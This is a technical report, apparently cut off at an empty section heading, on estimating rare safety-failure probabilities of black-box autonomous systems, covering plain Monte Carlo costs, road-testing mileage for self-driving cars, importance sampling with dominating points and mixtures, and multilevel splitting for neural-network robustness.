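# Estimating the probability of rare safety failures in black-box autonomous systems by importance sampling, multilevel splitting and learned failure regions

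## Estimating the probability of a rare failure by simulation

Rare-event simulation is a branch of statistics and operations research that studies events so uncommon that an ordinary number of simulated trials would probably never produce one. Its older uses are in queueing, finance, insurance and machine reliability. More recently, researchers have applied it to autonomous systems, especially self-driving cars, whose safety depends on failures that may occur once in many millions of trials. Such a system is often too complicated for anyone to predict on paper when it will fail, so the tester can only run it many times and infer from the results how often it would fail in use.

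*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the problems with the alternatives. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a design, fails on complex models. Fixed catalogues of test scenarios, such as Euro NCAP's, come from databases of crashes between human drivers. Road testing is extremely expensive because failures hardly ever happen. Simulation costs less per trial, but failures are rare there too, and the methods in this report are attempts to overcome that problem.

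### A car-following example

Suppose an automated car follows a human-driven one along a single lane. The simulator divides the drive into d short intervals and draws a random acceleration for the leading car in each. These accelerations form the input, a vector X = (X_1, …, X_d), and their probability distribution, p, is the input distribution. It could be Gaussian, for example, so that most changes of speed are gentle and the leading car only occasionally brakes hard. Its software controls how the automated car responds. The system fails if the gap between the cars closes to zero.

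The failure set S contains every sequence of accelerations that ends in a collision. The quantity to estimate is the failure probability

μ = P(X ∈ S), with X drawn from p.

This definition works only if the same accelerations always lead to the same outcome. If the car's sensors are noisy, the noise has to go into X as extra coordinates.

Most simulators record more than whether a collision occurred, so a score function s can assign each run a number measuring how close it came to failure. A run fails if its score is at or above a fixed level. Here the score could be minus the smallest gap between the cars during the run, in metres. A run in which the cars never came closer than 12 metres scores −12, a near miss at 30 centimetres scores −0.3, and a collision scores 0, which is the failure level.

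### What the tester knows and can observe

This literature uses "black box" in a narrow sense. For Arief and colleagues, the system's logic is unknown or too complicated to analyse, but the tester knows the input distribution and may change it. In the example, nobody can write down which acceleration sequences cause a crash, but the tester knows how likely each sequence is under p and can run the simulator on sequences from another distribution, such as one in which the leading car brakes hard all the time. A tester on a public road can do neither. Any error in p as a model of real traffic carries over into μ, however good the sampling is.

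Testers also differ in what they get back from a run. The least informative result is a pass/fail label, which doesn't distinguish a near miss from an uneventful drive, so passing runs give no information about where failures lie. Plain Monte Carlo needs only this label. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures common, then weights the results to correct for the change. It also needs only the label once someone has chosen that distribution.

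With a continuous score, the tester can rank the runs that did not fail and work towards failure in stages. Multilevel splitting, which estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, depends on such a ranking. Gradients add more information, because they give the rate at which the score changes with each of the d accelerations, and hence the direction in which a slightly worse scenario lies. To compute them exactly, however, the tester must differentiate through both the simulator and the car's software, which takes much more access than "black box" usually implies. Run counts may therefore not be a fair comparison between methods that assume different kinds of access.

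Finding failures is a different goal from estimating their probability. Many testing tools, such as adaptive stress testing, search for scenarios that make a system fail. Arief and colleagues regard such tools as practical but lacking in rigour, which is fair if the aim is to estimate a probability and perhaps harsh if the aim is to find bugs. Suppose a search finds 500 collisions. Engineers can study and fix them, but they cannot tell from the count alone whether the collisions lie in a region that has probability 10^-4 or 10^-12 under p. The share of searched runs that end in a crash measures how good the search is, and has little to do with how safe the car is. A search that finds nothing does not put an upper bound on μ either, unless the tester can also say how thoroughly it covered the inputs.

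To estimate the failure probability from the crashes, the tester has to account for how likely each crash was under p. Arief and colleagues point out that sampling failures more often does not by itself give a better estimate than plain Monte Carlo, because the weights that make this correction keep the estimate correct on average but can also inflate its variance.

### The cost of plain Monte Carlo

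Plain Monte Carlo is the yardstick for every other method. Draw n independent inputs from p, run the car on each, and let Z_i equal 1 if run i ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the share of failures,

μ̂ = (Z_1 + … + Z_n) / n.

It is correct on average, whatever the system does. The trouble lies in its spread. An absolute error of 10^-6 would be superb for a probability of one in ten and useless for one in a hundred million, so accuracy has to be relative to μ. The usual requirement is

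P(|μ̂ − μ| > εμ) ≤ δ,

where ε is the tolerated relative deviation and δ the tolerated chance of exceeding it.

The number of runs follows in a few lines. Each Z_i has mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ). The relative error, in the sense this literature gives the term, is the variance of one run's output divided by the squared mean:

RE = μ(1 − μ) / μ² = (1 − μ) / μ.

For small μ this is practically 1/μ. The average of n runs has variance μ(1 − μ)/n, and Chebyshev's inequality then gives

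P(|μ̂ − μ| > εμ) ≤ RE / (nε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ as soon as n ≥ RE/(δε²).

For an estimate within 10 per cent of the truth with 95 per cent confidence, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If μ = 10^-8, RE is about 10^8 and the bound requires 10^8/(0.05 × 0.01) = 2 × 10^11 runs. The bound is conservative because Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution. If the tester treats μ̂ as normally distributed, which is reasonable once the runs contain a few dozen failures, the requirement falls to n = 1.96² × RE/ε², or about 4 × 10^10. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of 10^(r+2) runs for a 10 per cent error when the probability is near 10^-r, which is 10^10 runs here. This figure is lower because its 10 per cent error is one standard deviation, and an estimate falls within one standard deviation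 of the truth only about two-thirds of the time.

Under the normal approximation, the tester needs to observe about 384 collisions for 10 per cent accuracy, however common or rare collisions are, but rarer collisions take longer to observe. At one simulated drive per second, observing 384 collisions at μ = 10^-8 would take a single computer more than 1,200 years. More computers would shorten this, but Monteiro and colleagues mention industrial simulations in which one run takes up to several days of processor time.

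A sharper inequality would not make the method work. Suppose the tester can do a million runs and μ is 10^-8. With 99 per cent probability, no run fails and the estimate is zero. Otherwise, at least one run fails and the estimate is at least 10^-6, a hundred times too high. Arief and colleagues prove a general version of this result, using a parameter γ that measures rarity, such as the risk score a run must reach to count as a failure. If μ shrinks exponentially as γ grows, and the number of runs grows only polynomially in γ, the probability of missing the accuracy target tends to 1.

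If no run fails, the tester can still set an upper limit on the failure probability μ. The probability that n independent runs all pass is (1 − μ)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives μ ≈ 3/n, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. This is the rule of three: after n runs without a failure, μ is at most about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. To claim an upper limit of 10^-8, the tester needs about 300 million runs without a failure. This is far fewer than 4 × 10^10, but the claim is weaker because μ could still be 10^-9 or 10^-15. A single failure in the n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

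| μ | Clean runs needed to show that μ is no larger (95%) | Runs for 10% accuracy, normal approximation | Runs for 10% accuracy, Chebyshev bound | ln(1/μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 3 × 10^4 | 4 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^7 | 9.2 |
| 10^-6 | 3 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^9 | 13.8 |
| 10^-8 | 3 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^11 | 18.4 |

From the first row to the last, every run count rises by a factor of 10,000, while the logarithm in the last column only doubles. A better method might have a run count that grows with the logarithm instead. Arief and colleagues say that an estimator has an efficiency certificate if, for given ε and δ, it meets the accuracy requirement above with a number of runs that grows only polynomially in log(1/μ). For example, if the number of runs grew with the square of the logarithm, reducing μ from 10^-4 to 10^-8 would require four times as many runs. When the estimate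 is an average of independent runs, showing that RE grows no faster than such a polynomial is enough for a certificate.

Older work calls the same property logarithmic or weak efficiency. A stronger property, bounded relative error, keeps RE below a fixed ceiling however rare the failure becomes. Arief and colleagues chose the word "certificate" partly because regulators and manufacturers need to certify physical systems, but it can mislead, since the certificate applies to the estimator and not to the safety of the car. It also describes only how the estimator behaves as μ shrinks, so an estimator can have a certificate and still need a lot of computation at the particular μ that matters. Proving that an estimator has one normally requires detailed knowledge of the failure set, which is not available for a black-box system.

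### What driving on real roads can measure

The same arithmetic applies to road testing, with miles in place of runs. The standard reference is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report in which Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Their benchmark was the 2013 US fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 10^-8 per mile.

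They use the rule of three to calculate that a fleet with no fatal failures must drive 275 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate is no worse than the human one. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20 per cent requires observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent improvement on human drivers, a fleet must drive more than 11 billion miles. Detecting a 5 per cent improvement takes 215 billion.

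Kalra and Paddock converted these distances into time by imagining 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Such a fleet would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion. Google's fleet had 55 vehicles and had covered roughly 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone, and named simulation among the methods that should supplement it. They warned that some uncertainty would probably remain even with such methods when the cars reached the public.

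The assumption about fleet size is out of date. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million, so the fleet now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, more than twice what the assumed 100 cars would cover in a year.

That is enough to measure several kinds of harm. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, regardless of fault, and reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or worse. The published differences imply that Waymo's vehicles had about 180 injury crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15 per cent. In the most severe category they had about 3 crashes, where the human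 benchmark implies 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of that size, but the rate remains very uncertain, because an exact 95 per cent interval around a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8.

These are the operator's own figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made an independent comparison with human drivers using about 50 million earlier Waymo miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the institute found an 81 per cent lower rate of injury crashes, close to Waymo's number. It also reports that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent above the human one, though the sample there was small. Crash rates cannot be checked in this way for Waymo's competitors because, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains, they must report crashes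 but not miles.

Waymo says that it has not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles required for 95 per cent confidence. Federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, on the news site tucson.com, reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle. Whether that counts as a failure of the automated car depends on how one defines failure, and with so few deaths the definition can determine the result. At the present pace, driving Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years.

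Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, because its freeway mileage is still small, and SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that the company has suspended freeway rides in all its markets. The comparison pools miles from every software and hardware release to date, since splitting them by release would reduce statistical power. Pooling is sensible for judging the fleet's effect on road safety, but a new release has no driverless miles of its own when someone has to decide whether to deploy it.

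## Importance sampling and the underestimates it can hide

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a proposal distribution instead of from p, and the method's success depends on that proposal. A good proposal can reduce the number of runs needed from millions to a few thousand. If the proposal is bad, the estimate can be several times too low and still have a small error bar.

### Weighting the draws

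Let q(x) be the density of the proposal distribution. The failure probability is the integral of p over the failure set S, and multiplying and dividing by q turns it into an average over the proposal:

μ = ∫_S p(x) dx = ∫_S [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx = E_q[L(X) · 1(X ∈ S)], where L(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The indicator 1(X ∈ S) equals 1 for a failing input and 0 otherwise, and L is the likelihood ratio. The tester draws X_1, …, X_n from q, runs the system on each, and averages the weights of the failures:

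μ̂ = (1/n) × [L(X_1)·1(X_1 ∈ S) + … + L(X_n)·1(X_n ∈ S)].

If the proposal makes a braking sequence a thousand times more common than it is under p, each crash from that sequence counts as a thousandth of a crash. A crash from a sequence that the proposal makes rarer counts as more than one.

The first equation shows that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is μ, for any proposal q that is positive at every failing input where p is positive. If q can never produce some of these failures, the estimate leaves out their probability.

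Unbiasedness does not limit the spread. The mean square of one run's output is E_q[L² · 1(X ∈ S)], which equals E_p[L · 1(X ∈ S)] because one factor of L converts the average over q back into an average over p. The relative error is therefore

RE = E_p[L(X) · 1(X ∈ S)] / μ² − 1.

The average in this formula is over p, so RE is small only if the weights are small at the failures that the input distribution would produce, including those the proposal hardly ever draws.

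If a system has a single input, X ~ N(0,1), and fails when X ≥ 4, its failure probability μ is 3.17 × 10^-5 and plain Monte Carlo has an RE of about 31,600. Drawing from N(4,1) instead makes about half the runs fail and reduces RE to 4.5. The weight is L(x) = exp(8 − 4x), so no failure has a weight above e^-8, or about 0.00034. By the normal approximation, an estimate within 10 per cent of the truth at 95 per cent confidence then requires about 1,700 runs instead of 12 million.

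### The ideal proposal

There is a proposal with no variance at all, the input distribution restricted to the failures:

q*(x) = p(x)/μ for x in S, and 0 elsewhere.

Every draw from q* is a failure with weight p(x)/q*(x) = μ, so a single run gives the exact failure probability. Statisticians call q* the zero-variance proposal. Nobody can use it directly, because writing down its density requires already knowing μ, and restricting it to the failure set S requires a description of S, which is not available for a black-box system.

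q* is still a useful target, because a proposal close to it gives an estimate with small variance. In the cross-entropy method, for example, the tester repeatedly refits a simple family of distributions to bring it closer to q*. Closeness is hard to judge because a proposal can resemble q* over one part of the failure set, where all the draws land, and be very different from it over another part.

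### Accelerated evaluation of lane changes

Engineers at the University of Michigan introduced importance sampling to the testing of automated cars under the name "accelerated evaluation", a phrase they first used in work on car-following. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) then applied the method to a slower car cutting in ahead of the automated one.

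Zhao and colleagues based their input distribution on lane changes recorded by instrumented cars in Ann Arbor. Of the 403,581 lane changes recorded, they used the roughly 174,000 in which the gap between the two cars was closing. They fitted distributions for three quantities at the moment of the cut-in: the speed of the car changing lanes, the gap to the car behind, and the time to collision. The car under test was a model of a car with adaptive cruise control and an emergency-braking system based on a 2011 Volvo V60. The proposal distribution skewed the gap and the time to collision towards dangerous values, and the cross-entropy method set the amount of skew.

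They estimated the rates of conflicts (in which the automated car came too close to the other car), crashes, and moderate-to-fatal injuries. They ran each simulation until the 80 per cent confidence interval extended no more than 20 per cent either side of the estimate. They then divided the miles of ordinary driving needed for that precision by the miles driven in the accelerated simulation.

| Event | Miles of ordinary driving | Miles in accelerated simulation | Reported speed-up |
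|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only a small part of these ratios. The rest comes from leaving out the driving between lane changes. For conflicts, the accelerated method needed 364 simulated lane changes and plain Monte Carlo needed 5,900, a reduction by a factor of 16. A closing lane change occurred once every 7.64 miles on the road, while a simulated one covered about 0.045 miles, so simulating only lane changes cuts the distance by a factor of about 170 before any reweighting. If the crash runs were of similar length, importance sampling contributed a factor of about 70 there. Zhao and colleagues say that the acceleration comes from both sources, but a reader who takes 11,700 as the gain over plain simulation of the same scenario will greatly overestimate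 it.

They also ran the unaccelerated simulation for conflicts and found that the two estimates converged to the same rate. This is the most convincing check available for an importance sampler, but it is practical only when failures are common enough for plain Monte Carlo to find them. Conflicts were common enough, since the run counts imply a probability of about 0.7 per cent per lane change. At a failure probability of 10^-8, the tester cannot make this check and must rely on the proposal being right.

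### Dominating points

Moving the mean of a Gaussian input distribution to the most likely failing input, a*, as the shift to N(4,1) did above, can give a poor proposal. The theory of large deviations, which describes how the probabilities of extreme events shrink, seems to support this choice, because a very rare event usually happens in something close to its most likely way. But *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) constructs cases where proposals chosen on this principle provably perform badly. In some of them, the variance shrinks more slowly than that of the naive estimator as the event becomes rarer.

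The weights explain why. Suppose p is N(0, I), so that the coordinates are independent standard normals, and the proposal is N(a, I) for some failing input a. The likelihood ratio is then

L(x) = exp(−|a|²/2) × exp(−a·(x − a)).

The first factor is a tiny constant. The second depends on the overshoot a·(x − a), whose sign shows which side of a plane the input x lies on. This plane passes through a and is perpendicular to the line from the origin to a. On the side away from the origin, the overshoot is positive and the weight is at most exp(−|a|²/2). On the near side, the weight grows exponentially with the distance from the plane.

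Suppose the system has two inputs and fails if either reaches 4. The failures (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally likely under p. With the proposal centred on (4, 0), the first has a weight of e^-8, about 0.0003, and the second a weight of e^8, about 3,000. The proposal very rarely produces the second failure, and when it does, that one draw outweighs millions of others.

A reliable proposal therefore needs enough centres for every failing input to be on the far side of at least one plane. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, state the condition for a general Gaussian input distribution N(λ, Σ), with mean λ and covariance matrix Σ. A set of points A is a dominating set for S if every x in S has at least one a in A with

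(a − λ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a) ≥ 0,

and if removing any point from A would break this property. The members of A are the dominating points. Each is the likeliest failing input in its own half-space, so it represents one local way of failing.

The number of dominating points depends on the shape of the failure set. A convex set, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, has only one. The two-input example above has two, (4, 0) and (0, 4). If the system failed whenever the inputs left a disc around the origin, every point on the disc's edge would be a dominating point, so no finite list could include them all.

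### Why the mixture works

Once the dominating points a_1, …, a_m are known, the remedy is to draw from a mixture. For each run the tester picks one of the points at random, with fixed positive probabilities α_1, …, α_m, and then draws the input from a Gaussian centred there with the original covariance:

q = α_1 N(a_1, Σ) + … + α_m N(a_m, Σ).

To see why this controls the variance, take p = N(0, I) again, with equal probabilities α_j = 1/m. Any failing input x is on the far side of the plane through some a_j. The mixture density at x is at least 1/m times the density of that component, so the weight of x is at most m·exp(−|a_j|²/2). This in turn is at most m·exp(−|a*|²/2), because a* is the dominating point closest to the origin. Every weight in S is now under one small ceiling. Putting that ceiling into the formula for RE gives

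RE ≤ m · exp(−|a*|²/2) / μ − 1.

Two further conditions ensure that μ is not much smaller than exp(−|a*|²/2). First, the coordinates of a* must grow no faster than a polynomial in the rarity parameter γ. Second, the failure set must contain a wedge of fixed size with its corner at a*, so that the set cannot narrow to a sliver there. Arief and colleagues prove that the mixture has an efficiency certificate under these conditions. The conditions hold, for example, when the system fails whenever a piecewise linear score function exceeds a fixed level.

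In their longer paper, Arief and colleagues extend the theorem to most light-tailed input distributions. Instead of shifting the mean, they use exponential tilting, which multiplies the density by e^(s·x) and rescales it. For a Gaussian, the two are the same. This version assumes that the failure set has orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that if an input fails, every input at least as extreme in all coordinates fails too. It also requires that the tilt s needed to reach a* grows at most polynomially in γ, and that the tilted density just beyond a* decays no faster than polynomially.

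Sadowsky and Bucklew's 1990 work is cited as an origin of the mixture idea. Earlier theorems assumed that the failure set expands in proportion to γ. Newer theorems instead set conditions on the geometry of the set, which suits failure sets that have no simple formula.

The theorem requires a list of the dominating points, which nobody can produce for a black-box system. Deep-PrAE trains a neural network to approximate the failure set and searches for the dominating points of that approximation. Without such an approximation, a tester has to assume that the proposal covers all the dominating points.

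### What happens when a dominating point is missing

Arief and colleagues show that when a proposal misses a dominating point, the estimates can look excellent, without the noise that would alert the tester. In their example X is standard normal, and the system fails if X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, with k between 0 and 3. The proposal, N(γ,1), covers the dominating point at γ but misses the one at −kγ. They prove that the true relative error grows exponentially in γ. But if the number of runs n grows only polynomially in γ, the estimate settles near P(X ≥ γ), the probability of the covered side alone, and the relative error computed from the sample grows only in proportion to γ. For a fixed tolerance, the chance that either of these last two results fails is of order γ/n.

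With γ = 4 and k = 0.9, the system fails if X ≥ 4 or X ≤ −3.6. The two sides have probabilities of 3.17 × 10^-5 and 1.59 × 10^-4, so the failure probability μ is 1.91 × 10^-4. The missed side, X ≤ −3.6, contains more than 80 per cent of it.

A draw from N(4,1) lands at or below −3.6 with probability 1.5 × 10^-14, so a tester who takes 10,000 draws will almost certainly see no failures on that side. About half the draws fail, all of them at X ≥ 4, and the resulting estimate is about 3.2 × 10^-5, roughly a sixth of the true value. The standard error computed from the same draws is only about 2 per cent of the estimate.

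The table compares three ways of using 10,000 runs on this problem. The mixture gives equal probability to N(4,1) and N(−3.6,1).

| Drawing from | Usual result | Usual reported standard error | True RE per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| p itself (plain Monte Carlo) | About 2 failures, too few for a usable estimate | Around 70% | 5,200 |
| N(4,1) | 3.2 × 10^-5, six times too low | 2.1% | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| The two-point mixture | 1.9 × 10^-4, correct | 2.5% | 6.3 |

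The wrong proposal gives a slightly smaller standard error than the right one, so a tester who chose the proposal with the smaller error would choose wrongly. More draws would not help. With a billion draws, the reported standard error would fall below 0.01 per cent, but the chance that even one of them landed on the missed side would still be about 1 in 70,000. Plain Monte Carlo is inefficient, but it reaches that side about once in 6,300 draws.

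The estimator is still unbiased. A draw at −3.6 would have a weight of e^22.4, or about 5 billion, and the average weight of draws on the missed side is about 10 billion. If many testers each repeated the experiment with 10,000 draws, all but about one in 7 billion would report something close to 3.2 × 10^-5. The exceptional one would report a failure probability of about a million. The average of all these results is exactly μ. Unbiasedness describes only that average, and a tester who runs the experiment once will almost certainly get the usual result.

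Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, show that the same problem arises for averages of independent inputs under a badly chosen proposal. They let the number of draws grow exponentially as the event becomes rarer, but too slowly for the estimate to converge. The estimator then either finds no failures or settles on the probability of a smaller event inside the failure set, which is X ≥ 4 in the example above. The sample variance can look acceptable throughout, because the sampler has not yet reached the region where the weights are huge.

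However, an estimator with high variance can still give good estimates. If k = 2 in the example, the missed side is X ≤ −8, which has a probability of 6 × 10^-16. The true relative error of N(4,1) is then about nine million times that of plain Monte Carlo. Yet 10,000 draws almost always give μ to within a few per cent, because the missed side contributes almost nothing to μ. Choi and Glynn discuss a similar two-sided case, and argue that the better of two proposals can depend on the computing budget and the accuracy required, which are left out when only variances are compared. So a proposal can safely omit a dominating point if that point's region has negligible probability under p. This is little help with a black-box system, because a tester cannot judge the probability of a region without knowing that it exists.

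A partial safeguard is to draw some inputs from p, which statisticians call a defensive mixture. If one draw in ten comes from p, no weight can exceed 10, and the method never needs more than about ten times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. In the worked example, such a mixture with N(4,1) would take about 1,000 of its 10,000 draws from p. There is an 85 per cent chance that none of those would reach the missed side, in which case the estimate would still be six times too low. A single draw that did reach it would add 0.001 to the estimate, pushing it well above the truth, but the standard error would also jump, alerting the tester to a problem. The mixture therefore limits how much worse than plain Monte Carlo the method can be, but it detects a missed region only when plain Monte Carlo would have had a fair chance of finding it.

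### How weights degrade with dimension

With many inputs, the weights can become useless even when the proposal looks close to p. Suppose p is N(0, I) in d dimensions, and the tester widens it slightly, to N(0, 1.44·I), in the hope of drawing more extreme inputs. Each coordinate now has a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. For one coordinate with proposal variance s², the mean squared weight under the proposal is

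E_q[L²] = s² / √(2s² − 1),

which is 1.0502 for s² = 1.44. The average weight is always 1, so in one dimension the weights hardly vary. But the coordinates are independent and their weights multiply, so in d dimensions the mean square is 1.0502^d.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Safety-Critical Systems* describes a car-following test with 15 random inputs, one for every four seconds of a one-minute drive. The mean squared weight is 2.1 in 15 dimensions, which is tolerable, but it rises to about 130 in 100 dimensions and about 5 × 10^16 in 784, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image.

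The two distributions barely overlap in 784 dimensions. Nearly all draws from p lie in a thin shell around the origin with a radius of about 28, while draws from the wider proposal lie in a shell with a radius of about 33.6. Both shells are only one or two units thick. A typical draw from the proposal has a weight of around 10^-13. The expected weight is 1 only because a very few draws have enormous weights, and an ordinary sample will contain none of them. In 15 dimensions the radii are about 3.9 and 4.6, and the shells largely overlap.

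Choi and Glynn's rule is that this requires roughly exp(d × D) draws in the present notation, where D is a relative entropy that measures the mismatch, per coordinate, between the proposal and the input distribution restricted to failures. A value of 0.03, about the mismatch between p and the widened proposal here, multiplies the number of draws by 1.6 in 15 dimensions and by about 10^10 in 784.

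High dimension alone does not cause this problem, because a coordinate that the proposal leaves unchanged contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the weight. If a 784-dimensional system had a single dominating point at distance 4 from the origin, shifting the mean to that point would cap every failure's weight at e^-8, as in one dimension. But the tester would need to know which direction to shift in. For a black-box system, testers usually adjust all the coordinates at once instead, and estimate the adjustments from a limited sample. Small errors in hundreds of coordinates then multiply in the weights, as the factors of 1.0502 do.

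## Multilevel splitting as used by Webb and colleagues

Importance sampling requires the tester to choose a proposal that covers the failures before knowing where they are. Multilevel splitting instead starts from the input distribution p and moves towards the failures in stages, keeping the highest-scoring inputs at each stage and exploring around them. It doesn't weight the draws by likelihood ratios, so it avoids the collapse of the weights in high dimensions. But it needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to failure, and it usually needs a great many runs.

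Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, trace multilevel splitting to work in the 1950s on particle transmission and the shapes of polymer molecules. They treat adaptive multilevel splitting (AMLS) as the same method that engineers call subset simulation. The method uses the samples to set the stages. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted AMLS to neural networks.

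### From counterexamples to probabilities

Formal verification of a neural network checks whether any permitted input violates a property that the network should satisfy. The verifier either produces a counterexample or proves that none exists. In one example from Webb and colleagues, a network steers an unmanned aircraft away from another aircraft, and ten properties rule out decisions that would lead to a collision.

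Webb and colleagues have two objections to asking whether a counterexample exists. Finding one shows that the network can fail, but not how robust it is otherwise. Proving that none exists may be infeasible, because the problem is NP-hard, so the computing time probably grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. They also argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that violations are sufficiently improbable.

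Webb and colleagues estimate μ = P(s(X) ≥ 0), where the score s is negative as long as the property holds. For an image classifier, s is the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the right class, so the label changes when s reaches 0. A formally verified network has μ = 0, but a network with μ = 0 can still have counterexamples if they lie in a set of inputs that has probability zero.

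A positive estimate proves that the network can fail, because the sampler has drawn a failing input, while an estimate of zero is only statistical evidence that it cannot.

In their experiments, p is usually a uniform distribution over small disturbances of one fixed input, such as noise added to every pixel of a photograph. μ is then the share of these disturbances that make the network fail. Estimating the network's failure rate in use would also require a model of the inputs it will receive.

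### The algorithm

AMLS places a series of levels L_1 < L_2 < … < L_K = 0 between ordinary scores and failure, and writes the failure probability as a product:

μ = P(s ≥ L_1) × P(s ≥ L_2 | s ≥ L_1) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

In the car-following example, perhaps one drive in ten brings the cars within 9 metres of each other. Of those drives, one in ten might bring them within 6 metres, and of those, one in ten within 4. The tester never has to estimate a probability much smaller than a tenth.

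The tester chooses the number of samples N, the fraction ρ to keep at each level, the number M of random moves per sample, and a threshold P_min below which an estimate counts as zero. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Draw N inputs from p, run the system on each, and set the running estimate to 1.
2. Sort the inputs by score. Set the next level L to the score that only the top fraction ρ of them reach, or to 0 if that score is already above 0.
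3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of inputs with scores of at least L. This share is ρ at every level except the last, provided no scores are tied.
4. If the running estimate is now below P_min, stop and return zero.
5. If L is 0, stop and return the running estimate.
6. Otherwise, draw N inputs with replacement from the survivors, which are the inputs that reached L. Most will be duplicates.
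7. Move each of the N inputs by M Metropolis–Hastings steps, then return to step 2.

The algorithm has to choose each level as it runs because nobody knows in advance what score one input in ten will reach. As published, Webb and colleagues' algorithm also resamples and moves the inputs once more after reaching level 0. This gives engineers a new set of failing inputs to study and doesn't change the estimate.

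Metropolis–Hastings is a general way of drawing from a distribution by a random walk. From the current input x, the sampler proposes a nearby input x′ with density g(x′|x) and runs the system on it. If s(x′) is below L, the sampler rejects the proposal and stays at x. Otherwise it accepts with probability

min{1, p(x′)g(x|x′) / [p(x)g(x′|x)]}.

With a uniform p and a symmetric proposal, the rule accepts every permitted input that scores at least L. If x follows p restricted to scores of at least L, so does the input after the step. The moves therefore turn duplicates into different inputs without changing the distribution they come from. Each proposal requires one run, whether or not the sampler accepts it.

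Webb and colleagues change earlier practice in two ways. They move all the inputs at each level, including the survivors, to reduce how similar the inputs become over many levels. They also adjust the step size of each walk to keep its acceptance rate near 23.4 per cent, halving the step when the rate is lower and increasing it by 2 per cent when the rate is higher.

### The cost of one estimate

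For μ = 3 × 10^-8, with ρ = 0.1, N = 10^4 and M = 1000, seven levels each contribute a factor of 0.1, and three-tenths of the inputs above the seventh level fail, so the product is 10^-7 × 0.3. After each of the seven levels, the sampler moves each of 10,000 inputs 1,000 steps, which takes 7 × 10^7 evaluations of the network in all. The initial draws add 10,000, and the extra round at level 0 brings the total to about 8 × 10^7.

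If every level supplied 10,000 independent inputs, the relative variance of each estimated factor P_k would be (1 − P_k)/(N·P_k), and these variances would approximately add up:

(7 × 9 + 0.7/0.3) / 10^4 ≈ 0.0065.

The idealised relative standard deviation is the square root of this, about 8.1 per cent. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 5 × 10^9 runs for the same accuracy.

The table repeats the calculation for other failure probabilities with the same settings, leaving out the extra round.

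| μ | Evaluations by splitting | Idealised relative standard deviation | Plain Monte Carlo runs for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 3 × 10^7 | 6.0% | 2.8 × 10^6 |
| 10^-6 | 5 × 10^7 | 7.3% | 1.9 × 10^8 |
| 3 × 10^-8 | 7 × 10^7 | 8.1% | 5.1 × 10^9 |
| 10^-12 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 10.4% | 9.3 × 10^13 |

When the failure probability is 10^-4, splitting with these settings takes ten times as much computation as plain Monte Carlo. The two methods take equal computation at a probability between 10^-5 and 10^-6, and below that the advantage of splitting grows very quickly.

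Seventy million evaluations take little time on a small network. Webb and colleagues report three minutes for 10^10 plain draws on their smallest one, which implies about 50 million evaluations a second. A driving simulator that takes one second per run would need more than two years on a single machine, and one that takes ten seconds would need 22 years. The N random walks can run in parallel, but the steps within each walk must run in sequence, as must the levels. With 10,000 machines, the one-second simulator would still need 7,000 consecutive runs, or about two hours. Reducing M to 20 would cut the total to 1.4 million runs, which one machine could finish in 16 days, but the moved inputs might then hardly differ from the duplicates they started as.

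### Experiments on collision detection

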